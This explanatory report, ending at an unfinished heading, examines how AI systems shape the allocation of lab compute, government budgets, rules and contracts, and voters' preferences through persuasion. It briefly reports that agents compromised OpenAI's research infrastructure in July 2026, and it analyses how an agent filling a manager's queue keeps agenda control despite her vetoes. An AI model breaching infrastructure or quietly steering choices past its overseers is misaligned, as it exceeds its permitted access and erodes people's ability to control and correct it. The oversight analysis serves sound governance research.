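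Competition for chips is fiercest at Google, because its cloud customers, search business and AI laboratory, DeepMind, all want the same ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai and other leaders decide who gets them, giving priority to what DeepMind needs to build leading models. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run, according to Andrew Dai, then a researcher there. Some of his colleagues abandoned their work.

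Managers can also take compute back quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

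### Choosing the experiments

Google has tried two ways of deciding which experiments get chips. At Google Brain, one of the two laboratories it merged in 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices moved with demand. Researchers pooled their credits, and some used a colleague's while the colleague was asleep or on holiday. Since the merger, compute has gone mainly to high-priority projects. Researchers who want more compute often pick short-term questions that could feed into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model, because leaders find those easier to justify.

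Dai wanted to build AI that understood images better after Gemini could not tell him from a photograph who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough chips for it and left to start a company. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's chip allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

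People made these decisions, and those who lost out could at least name who had made them. The decisions also show how large the effect of allocating chips can be. If an AI agent had ranked the proposals where Dai worked and put image understanding near the bottom, the same research would have gone undone, and perhaps nobody would have resigned over it.

### What agents consume and what they assign

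Most of the striking figures about AI in laboratories concern the compute that agents use, not the compute they assign. An agent that uses $2,000 of compute to check a researcher's code assigns almost none. An agent that chooses and launches a $50,000 training run assigns $50,000 of compute, even if it uses only $5 of compute to do so.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, valued the median researcher's daily use of AI at $2,400 in October, 62 per cent more than in September. At that rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, so its own costs are probably lower. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around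 the clock, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same findings.

Researchers start most of this work, but agents already assign small amounts of compute within the tasks people set. An agent chooses how long to keep trying, and it may start other agents to help. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen. A similar count in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, included helpers that the first agents had started.

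The evidence that they assign it in larger amounts is thin. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, against 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks staff handed over. Success varied a good deal with the kind of work:

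| Task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Launching a training run comes closest to assigning compute, because the run takes up chips that other projects could have used. But a 35 per cent success rate measures only whether the agent got the run started, and a researcher had probably already chosen the experiment. Monitoring affects allocation only if the agent may stop or restart a run by itself, since the researcher still decides when the agent just reports a fault and waits.

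OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system. In September it sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. The finding is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because the share is measured in tokens and a decision takes very few. An agent's two-sentence recommendation to drop a project might redirect more compute than a thousand lines of its code.

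Asking researchers where their ideas came from gives better evidence. Staff who refine models after their main training, and those who work on safety, credited people with all the core ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who work on the main training described developing some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with planning experiments and judging research. One of the researchers thought he was still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident this would last.

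*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record how they distribute compute and what agents may do without approval. It cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts. If a laboratory used such predictions to order its queue of experiments, the model would have agenda control over the laboratory's research, even if a person approved each run.

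OpenAI's researchers also seem willing to run fewer experiments so they can use agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. Nobody had to make that trade, and people are often generous with hypothetical budgets. Still, agents run on the same kinds of chips that train models, so each team has to divide its compute between having agents think about experiments and running them.

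### A hundred units and a veto

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute a week. Its directors reserve 50 for customers and 20 for training the next model, and let an agent assign the remaining 30 to experiments that researchers have proposed. A manager can veto any job before it starts. If she read the whole queue and assigned the units herself, she would choose the same jobs as the agent for 18 of the 30 units and use the other 12 differently. One large job takes 6 of those 12 units, and six small jobs take 1 each.

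| What the manager does | Units that go where the agent chose | Units she would have spent differently | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 30 | 12 | 0% |
| Checks only jobs of 5 units or more, and reassigns what she vetoes | 24 | 6 | 20% |
| Vetoes every job she dislikes, and lets the agent propose replacements | 30 | up to 12 | 40% |
| Vetoes every job she dislikes, and reassigns the units from the full queue | 18 | 0 | 40% |

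If the agent fills every gap left by a manager's vetoes, it still chooses where all 30 units go, even if she vetoes 40 per cent of its choices and so appears to be in control. She can block jobs she objects to, but she never sees the ones the agent left at the bottom of the queue. To control the 30 units she has to read the queue herself, and the laboratory uses the agent so that she doesn't have to.

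A low override rate may mean only that the agent has learned what the manager wants, as with an investor's trades. But a manager who never checks the agent's decisions cannot tell whether she and the agent disagree about 2 units or 12.

Scarcity also makes it harder to veto a use of chips. After a veto, the chips sit idle until someone finds another use for them, and a manager whose colleagues are short of chips will not want to explain why some of hers are idle. The volume of work that agents produce makes oversight harder still. At OpenAI's October rate, a researcher who reviewed everything her agents did would have nearly six days' worth of work to read each day.

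The agent's influence also extends beyond the 30 units to the 20-unit training run. The directors use the experiments to decide what goes into that run, so they can only choose among ideas that the agent let somebody test. If the agent favoured quick, measurable improvements over slower work on safety, the next model would probably reflect that, even though the directors made every decision about its training.

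### Price, limits and rules for everyone else

Outside the laboratories, companies ration compute mostly by price. Many AI providers charge by the token, so a customer's bill rises with every request, according to Jacobs's *At Nvidia, compute already costs more than employees*. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI tools, used up its annual AI budget in four months, and then set a spending limit for each user, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*. The consulting firm Accenture tried to reduce AI use among non-technical staff after finding that they were spending heavily on jobs such as turning PDF files into presentations.

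Providers also use rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, and usage policies, which forbid certain purposes at any price. A start-up may have to wait even if it can pay for more, and a request for help writing malware should be refused.

AI companies, more than their models, decide who gets computing power. If a provider swapped its model for another and kept the same prices, limits and rules, the same people would still lack access. In Lazar's terms, the model is closer to a tool here, since executives can raise the limits and it can't.

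The model has more influence where the rules need interpreting. Two models with the same usage policy may differ on whether to answer a nurse who asks about lethal doses, in which case the choice of model determines who gets an answer. Many newer models can improve an answer by using more compute, and a model that decides how long to work on each question divides computing power among users. Each decision involves little compute, but these decisions can add up because OpenAI's products have around a billion users.

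### Compute governance as a limit

Governments and companies can use their control of chips to limit what people and AI systems do, which is called compute governance. Sastry and colleagues group its uses into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Governments could require cloud providers to report very large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. They could subsidise compute for research that the market neglects. They could also require several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts, so that no company could go ahead alone. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

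Such controls can restrain agents as well as companies, because agents need chips to run. They work much better on training than on everyday use. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a noticeable amount of power, while one copy of a finished model needs relatively little of either and is hard to find once somebody has stolen or published it.

To enforce any rule about how companies divide their compute, an outsider has to know what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job, publish the totals about every two weeks and let an independent auditor check them. A research job's log entry would name any agent that started it, and an agent's entry would list the research jobs it launched. Those entries would separate the compute that agents use themselves from the compute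 they assign to research jobs.

Their aim is to slow the riskiest research without switching chips off. In their example, a company cuts research that makes models more capable from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a similar shift if automated research crosses a danger threshold, though they are not sure its benefits would outweigh its costs.

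OpenAI's experience in August suggests that it is easier to redirect computing power than to reduce its use. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on that model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop. The total fell by only about 2 per cent because researchers had found other uses for the chips. Anyone writing a rule that restricts one kind of work has to consider where the compute will go next, since it could go to customer service or to an equally risky experiment.

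Better algorithms weaken these rules over time, because a developer can get the same result with fewer chips. A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in a personal comment that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the speed-up in AI research (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If that is right, a cap on total compute would slow the research less each year unless regulators kept lowering the cap.

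The other drawback is that a government that can cut off a reckless laboratory's computing can also cut off a critic's, and a register of who computes what could expose trade secrets and private data. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and reserving controls on chips for dangers serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

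## Government: AI systems in budgets, procurement, rules and advice

Governments allocate resources by spending tax money and by making rules that require others to spend. A rule that railways must inspect their track twice a year moves money into inspection, though none of it passes through the treasury. By 2026, an AI system may well have written part of the draft of a public rule, such as a cap on training runs.

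### From accident report to finished bridge

Suppose a transport ministry has €40 million to reduce deaths at level crossings, where roads cross railway lines. An AI system can influence any of the seven stages of deciding how to spend it.

| Stage | What an AI system might do | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Sort accident reports and letters by theme | Whether crossings or unlit rural roads reach the minister's desk |
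| Evidence | Summarise research on barriers, bridges and warning lights | Which studies the officials know about |
| Options | Write up three plans with costs | Whether closing crossings altogether is one of the plans |
| Consultation | Group several thousand public comments | Whether a train driver's specific warning ends up under "general opposition" |
| Drafting | Write the legal text | Whether a "busy" crossing means 500 cars a day or 1,000 |
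| Vote | Brief members of parliament and suggest questions | What members notice in a bill that few of them have read in full |
| Implementation | Check builders' bids and rank the crossings | Which firm gets paid and which town waits |

People can decide at every one of these stages, and only members of parliament may vote, but some of the choices that move the most money look like clerical work. Suppose a bill divides €40 million equally among busy crossings, and 200 crossings carry more than 500 cars a day while 80 carry more than 1,000. If the bill sets the threshold at 500, each of the 200 crossings gets €200,000. If it sets the threshold at 1,000, 80 crossings get €500,000 each and the other 120 get nothing. Parliament might pass either bill without discussing the threshold. If the minister specified the number, the model only wrote it into the bill, but if she asked for "a bill on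 busy crossings", the model chose it, and another model might have chosen differently.

Influence is also harder to notice the earlier it comes in a decision. A builder whose bid fails gets a letter and can appeal, but nobody tells the public that closing the crossings was never on the list of plans. Leaving that option off the list is agenda control, because it limits what the minister can choose.

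### Albania's minister for tenders

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software called Diella would join his cabinet. It would manage and award all public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, and make them "100% free of corruption", according to The Express Tribune (2025). Diella began that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it.

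The working plan is much narrower. According to DESIblitz, officials would use Diella to draft the description of the work, set the conditions that bidders must meet, fix the maximum price and check bidders' documents. A human expert would sign off on each of these. Diella could still have a good deal of influence, because the conditions can decide a tender before anyone bids. For example, if bidders must have built three similar bridges in the past five years, only one firm may be eligible.

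A year after parliament approved the cabinet, even this plan for Diella, the best-known case of an AI system in government, had barely begun. The head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its managers had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). An IT expert told DW, the German broadcaster, that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

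Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the agency's director and deputy director and ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders do not include the contract to develop Diella, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the system itself for wrongdoing. But if the accusations are true, they expose a weakness in Rama's idea, because the people who configure a model, choose its documents and approve its recommendations may take bribes even though the model cannot.

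It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for a bad award. The government never named a person responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Rama later announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, contrary to his first proposal. The change is sensible, because a losing bidder who can read the file has less need to trust the software.

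Rama's government also plans AI assistants for 83 members of parliament, the number of seats his Socialists won in 2025. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that the assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. If they do work, the executive will be supplying briefings to members of parliament, whose job includes questioning the executive.

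### Rules in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation has gone further than Albania, although it has made fewer public promises. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules help prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions, and they determine how much airlines and pipeline operators must spend on safety.

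More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter typed a topic into the department's version of Gemini, which produced something that looked like the official notice of a proposed rule. One staff member recalled that the text of the rule seemed to be missing. The presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues "We want good enough," according to notes of the meeting. He said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

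Gemini could still influence a rule if it writes only the background and officials write the requirements. American agencies have to give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down a rule whose reasoning is poor. If an official settles on a requirement and then has a model write the justification, the stated reasons will have played no part in the decision. She may also skip the thinking that would have changed her mind.

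The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, but had not published it when ProPublica reported the plan, so outsiders could not judge it. Staff worried that errors could lead to lawsuits or deaths. The department also had fewer people to catch them, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as Zerzan had suggested, and one called the claim largely marketing.

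The United Arab Emirates also promotes AI as a way to make law faster. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to help write and amend laws. The government forecast that this would make the process 70 per cent faster, the Financial Times reported. Speed is a poor measure of success, because some of the time spent making a law goes to finding out whom it would hurt.

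### Contracts and grants

Cancelling existing spending is quicker than writing rules, and AI systems have already influenced it. In early 2025 an engineer from the cost-cutting team DOGE wrote a program for the US Department of Veterans Affairs that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" (fit for cancellation). A ProPublica investigation of the code, published that June, found that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each one. It also valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said that its own staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. That review is important because the model could miss essential details, such as an explanation on page 30 of what a piece of hospital equipment does.

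The DOGE staff who ran humanities grants through ChatGPT that spring seem to have skipped this step. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), their prompt asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and they adopted the answers wholesale when they ended more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum for wanting to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". It also flagged a study of how the plastics industry had influenced local government, giving only "#DEI" as the analysis.

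A simple search for the word "inclusive" might well have caught the museum grant, so ChatGPT may have changed nothing there. The choice of model probably mattered more for the plastics study, which is harder to explain by any rule that DOGE wrote down. Nobody seems to have rerun the whole list to see how many grants depended on the choice of model. DOGE's question also pushed every answer toward "yes", because almost any humanities project relates to some group of people and the words "at all" gave the model little reason to answer "no".

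In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional, partly because they punished disfavoured ideas. The written exchange with ChatGPT made the government's motive unusually easy to prove.

### Does the advice change officials' choices?

These cases show people acting on AI output, but an official may have wanted the same result beforehand. Separating the two takes an experiment.

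In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a task close to a budget decision. They asked 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to act as mayors dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then revised it. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to lean liberal and some to lean conservative, and left the rest neutral. Members of both parties shifted their splits towards the leaning of their chatbot, after an average of about five messages. Those who said they knew more about AI shifted less.

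A real mayor would be harder to influence because her staff, voters and last year's budget constrain her. She also probably wouldn't be using a chatbot that somebody had deliberately slanted. But she might consult a chatbot every day for four years, which could increase its influence.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Two earlier rounds, with 605 and 904 other participants, had the same result. In the second of those rounds, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal, in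 which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in dealing with families claiming childcare benefits.

The Dutch result is some evidence that officials don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can respond to objections, and it doesn't show how officials behave when they have many recommendations to review in little time. Far more experiments have tested AI advice on members of the public than on officials, and legislators seldom take part. So the evidence that AI advice shifts spending is fairly good for members of the public in short exercises but thin for the people who approve budgets.

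### When everyone can write to the ministry

AI can also change public decisions by increasing the amount of material officials receive from outside, even when it doesn't advise them. In August 2026 Politico reported that error-ridden AI-written bills were overwhelming the lawyers who turn US House members' ideas into legal text, according to Moon (2026), *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Advocacy groups also send in chatbot drafts, according to Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026).

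Politico spoke to eight current and former officials. Babel's Ukrainian summary of the report describes draft bills that cite laws wrongly or cite ones that don't exist. One source said the lawyers spent longer correcting these drafts than they would have spent writing the bills from scratch. The people who brought the drafts often could not explain clearly what result they wanted. There was not yet a confirmed case of either chamber voting on a bill written entirely by AI. The lawyers have some reason to dislike software that might replace them, but all members share their time, so a sloppy draft from one office delays a careful bill from another.

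Writing a comment on a proposed rule, filing an appeal or requesting a public record takes effort, which keeps the number of submissions within what staff can read. Language models remove most of that effort, but many agencies still have a legal duty to process every submission. Each group does better by sending more, and as a result everyone waits longer. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this "congested bureaucracy".

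Government offices received floods of submissions before language models existed. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many records requests to American election offices that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received some 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Many of the fakes repeated the same few texts, which made them easier to spot. A language model can write each comment differently, so 50,000 comments from one sender look as if they came from 50,000 people.

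An agency whose staff can read 12,000 comments in a month can easily handle 3,000 genuine ones. If a campaign adds 57,000 synthetic comments, the staff can read only one comment in five, and four out of five genuine comments go unread. A software filter that catches 90 per cent of the synthetic comments and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine ones would cut the total to 8,550, which the staff could read. But two thirds of those would still be synthetic, and the filter would have rejected 150 citizens' comments without their knowledge.

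The campaign that sent 57,000 comments used AI as a tool, but a model that filters which comments an official reads has influence of its own, because it has agenda control over the consultation. Its mistakes may fall more heavily on people who write in a second language or who used a chatbot to tidy up a genuine complaint. Agencies may also defend themselves against mass comments with longer forms or charges for faster handling. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect these measures to favour people with money and time, and would prefer agencies to find ways of checking that a commenter is a real person without giving up privacy.

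According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), American agencies are developing tools that categorise public comments on proposed rules. The British government announced in May 2025 that its own tool, Consult, had analysed a live consultation for the first time. The Scottish Government had asked the public about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and received more than 2,000 responses, which Consult sorted into themes. The British government reported that the results were nearly identical to those of human analysts, and estimated that wider use could save officials 75,000 days of work a year.

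That is a good result for counting themes. But officials also consult the public to learn things they don't know, and only one surgeon may describe an unexpected complication. Evaluators should also test whether a consultation tool finds such responses.

How worrying overload is depends on who is writing. Some of the new submissions will come from people who could never afford a lawyer or who find official English difficult, and a ministry benefits from hearing from them for the first time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, but doubt that institutions have as long to adapt this time.

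### Human judgement as a cost

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) combines these pressures into a much darker forecast. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting larger dangers that are hard to see. The paper's argument concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can.

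The argument begins with AI systems that select information to hold people's attention. These systems make short, emotional problems look more urgent than slow, structural ones, and governments move money accordingly. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive compared with an algorithm, so institutions cut it out. Experts who work on prevention leave or get pulled into the latest emergency. After enough of these cycles, governments no longer have people who could challenge the AI systems' decisions, and training new ones costs too much. The systems still optimize for the values that people gave them decades earlier. Elections still happen and parliaments still pass budgets, but they no longer determine the real choices.

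Ministers chased headlines long before computers. Whether AI makes this worse depends on what people tell the systems to optimise. A social media feed that ranks posts by engagement probably rewards outrage. But a ministry could ask its system to rank problems by expected deaths, and level crossings might then rank above whatever was on the front page.

Of the steps, the second has the most support from past events. Zerzan's 20-minute drafts reflect a view of thinking time as waste. Justin Ubert, a Transportation Department official, told a government AI summit in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point", and predicted that humans would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". There is also evidence against this step. House lawyers found that skipping deliberation during drafting led to repair work later, and DOGE's shortcut ended in a court defeat. When errors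 have consequences and someone finds them, an institution has a reason to keep people who can think.

The evidence on whether AI use erodes government expertise is mixed. The Transportation Department had lost its lawyers to the administration's staff cuts before it planned to draft rules with Gemini. The shortage of people came first and made AI more attractive, whereas Sahoo describes AI use draining human capacity. Staff shortages and AI use could still reinforce each other, since a department that gets its rules from Gemini has less reason to rehire. The House staff who could not explain their own bills are a small early sign that AI use weakens understanding, though only a handful of insiders described them.

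The claim that old values will become fixed is the weakest part of the argument, because governments change their software, suppliers and instructions, and a new administration can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. The danger would be greater if agencies forgot what the instructions were, or if a whole government came to depend on one company's model and that company's rules about what the model may do.

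In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away without safeguards, and 25 to 35 years away with measures such as a right to contest decisions. A simulation can show that the steps are consistent with one another, but its dates depend on the assumed rate of skill decay, which nobody has yet measured in a ministry. Sahoo recommends protecting budgets for long-term prevention and requiring human deliberation on major choices, even when it is slower. These measures would be worth considering even if only the second step were right, because a ministry that has stopped practising judgement will be poorly prepared when the software fails.

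### Ministers have always had advisers

Civil servants usually draft ministers' bills, lobbyists supply clauses, and consultants choose which options to present. One view is that an AI draft is like a draft from any other adviser, and that the official who signs it is still responsible for it.

The humanities ruling gives this reply legal support, because the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Ascher concludes that language models are tools and that agencies should use them only where an accountable official can meaningfully check their work.

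But the court ruled 13 months after the cancellations, and by then a scholar might have abandoned her project or lost her job. The official's signature also means little if she has no time to read what she signs. Zerzan's timetable would give her a complete rule every 30 days, and the department has 100 fewer lawyers to do the work.

AI advice has both disadvantages and advantages compared with human advice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a court or a committee can question a civil servant under oath, while a model's account of its own reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. Departments that use the same model may also all make the same mistake, whereas human advisers tend to make different ones. But an investigator can rerun a model, which she cannot do with a civil servant. For example, she could remove every reference to race or sex from the grant descriptions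 that ChatGPT flagged, run it again, and count how many of its answers changed.

That works only if the agency has kept the prompt, the documents and the exact model version. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want agencies to record all three by default. An Albanian bidder checking a tender by hand would also need to see which conditions Diella drafted and which an official later changed.

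## Values: how AI systems change what people want resources spent on

An AI system can redirect money without drafting a bill or placing an order if it changes what voters and customers want.

Suppose a city will hold a referendum on a €30 million tram line, and a resident called Marek asks a chatbot whether trams are worth the money. His conversation affects the city's budget only if every step in a sequence of events happens.

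| Link | In Marek's case | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | He spends ten minutes discussing trams with a chatbot | Little, because most experiments pay people to take part |
| Changed belief or value | He comes to favour the tram line | A great deal, in tens of thousands of conversations |
| Persistence | He still favours it on polling day | Some, up to ten months later |
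| Changed vote or purchase | He votes yes, or buys a tram pass | Petition signatures and small donations, but not ballots |
| Changed allocation | The city builds the line | Small donations and pretend budgets |

Most experiments on belief change measure how much people agree with a policy, so they can't separate changes in beliefs from changes in values. Someone who comes to support a tram line may have learned that trams cut traffic, or may have started to care more about clean air than about low taxes.

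### Changing minds in ten minutes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid nearly 77,000 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten rounds, and then rated it again. The models were told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, in areas such as healthcare, education and the economy. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

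The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the models moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model that combined every persuasive feature would move people 15.9 points, and people who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

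Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. With that help, a small open model that can run on a laptop was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money or compute could build a persuasive chatbot, including one that argues for things the large companies' models would refuse to support.

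The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, but accuracy fell as the models made more claims. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

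Changing someone's choice of president is harder. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020 (Bailey and Torres, 2025). One of the researchers told *Scientific American* that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

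In the same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double figures. People had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, a chatbot could move opinion on an obscure spending question, like Marek's tram line, much further than opinion on which party should govern.

In Lin's experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. All had instructions to stick to the facts, so the gap probably comes from the models and their training. As with AI-made adverts, the model therefore has some counterfactual influence beyond the campaign's.

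*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers forced a model to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. People in these conversations were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot's claims will therefore depend mostly on whoever builds and instructs it.

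### What is left months later

A change of opinion has to last until a vote to affect it. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on people's opinions remained after one month. In Lin's experiment, about a third of the effect remained after the same period.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team that had tested the debaters asked participants to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

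These are effects of a single conversation. Nobody has measured what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day for years, as many people now do. Repeated conversations might stop an opinion from fading, as repeated adverts do, or people might get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop responding to them.

### From an opinion to a signature or a donation

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether people would act. They had 14,779 British adults talk to a model, either about a real petition or about something neutral. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare, and to sign one, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Persuasive conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than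 neutral ones in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the other. They also led people to donate an extra eight pence to the organisation behind the petition.

The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Instructing a model to give information was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. Officials who set budgets often respond to the people who write, sign and turn up, so a chatbot that changed nobody's mind about the tram line could still affect its funding by getting more of its supporters to lobby for it.

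Charitable giving is the one case where researchers have measured a conversation's effect on what people do with their money. In their last experiment with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to fundraisers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The fundraisers increased giving by about 6.6 pence per person, and Claude by about 21.3 pence.

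A £1 bonus is unusually easy to give away, though, and neither Claude nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Some of the money may also be money that would otherwise have gone to other causes. In the petition experiments, a persuasive conversation made people 6.1 points more likely to give their earnings to the petition's organisation rather than to an alternative charity.

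### Getting people to listen

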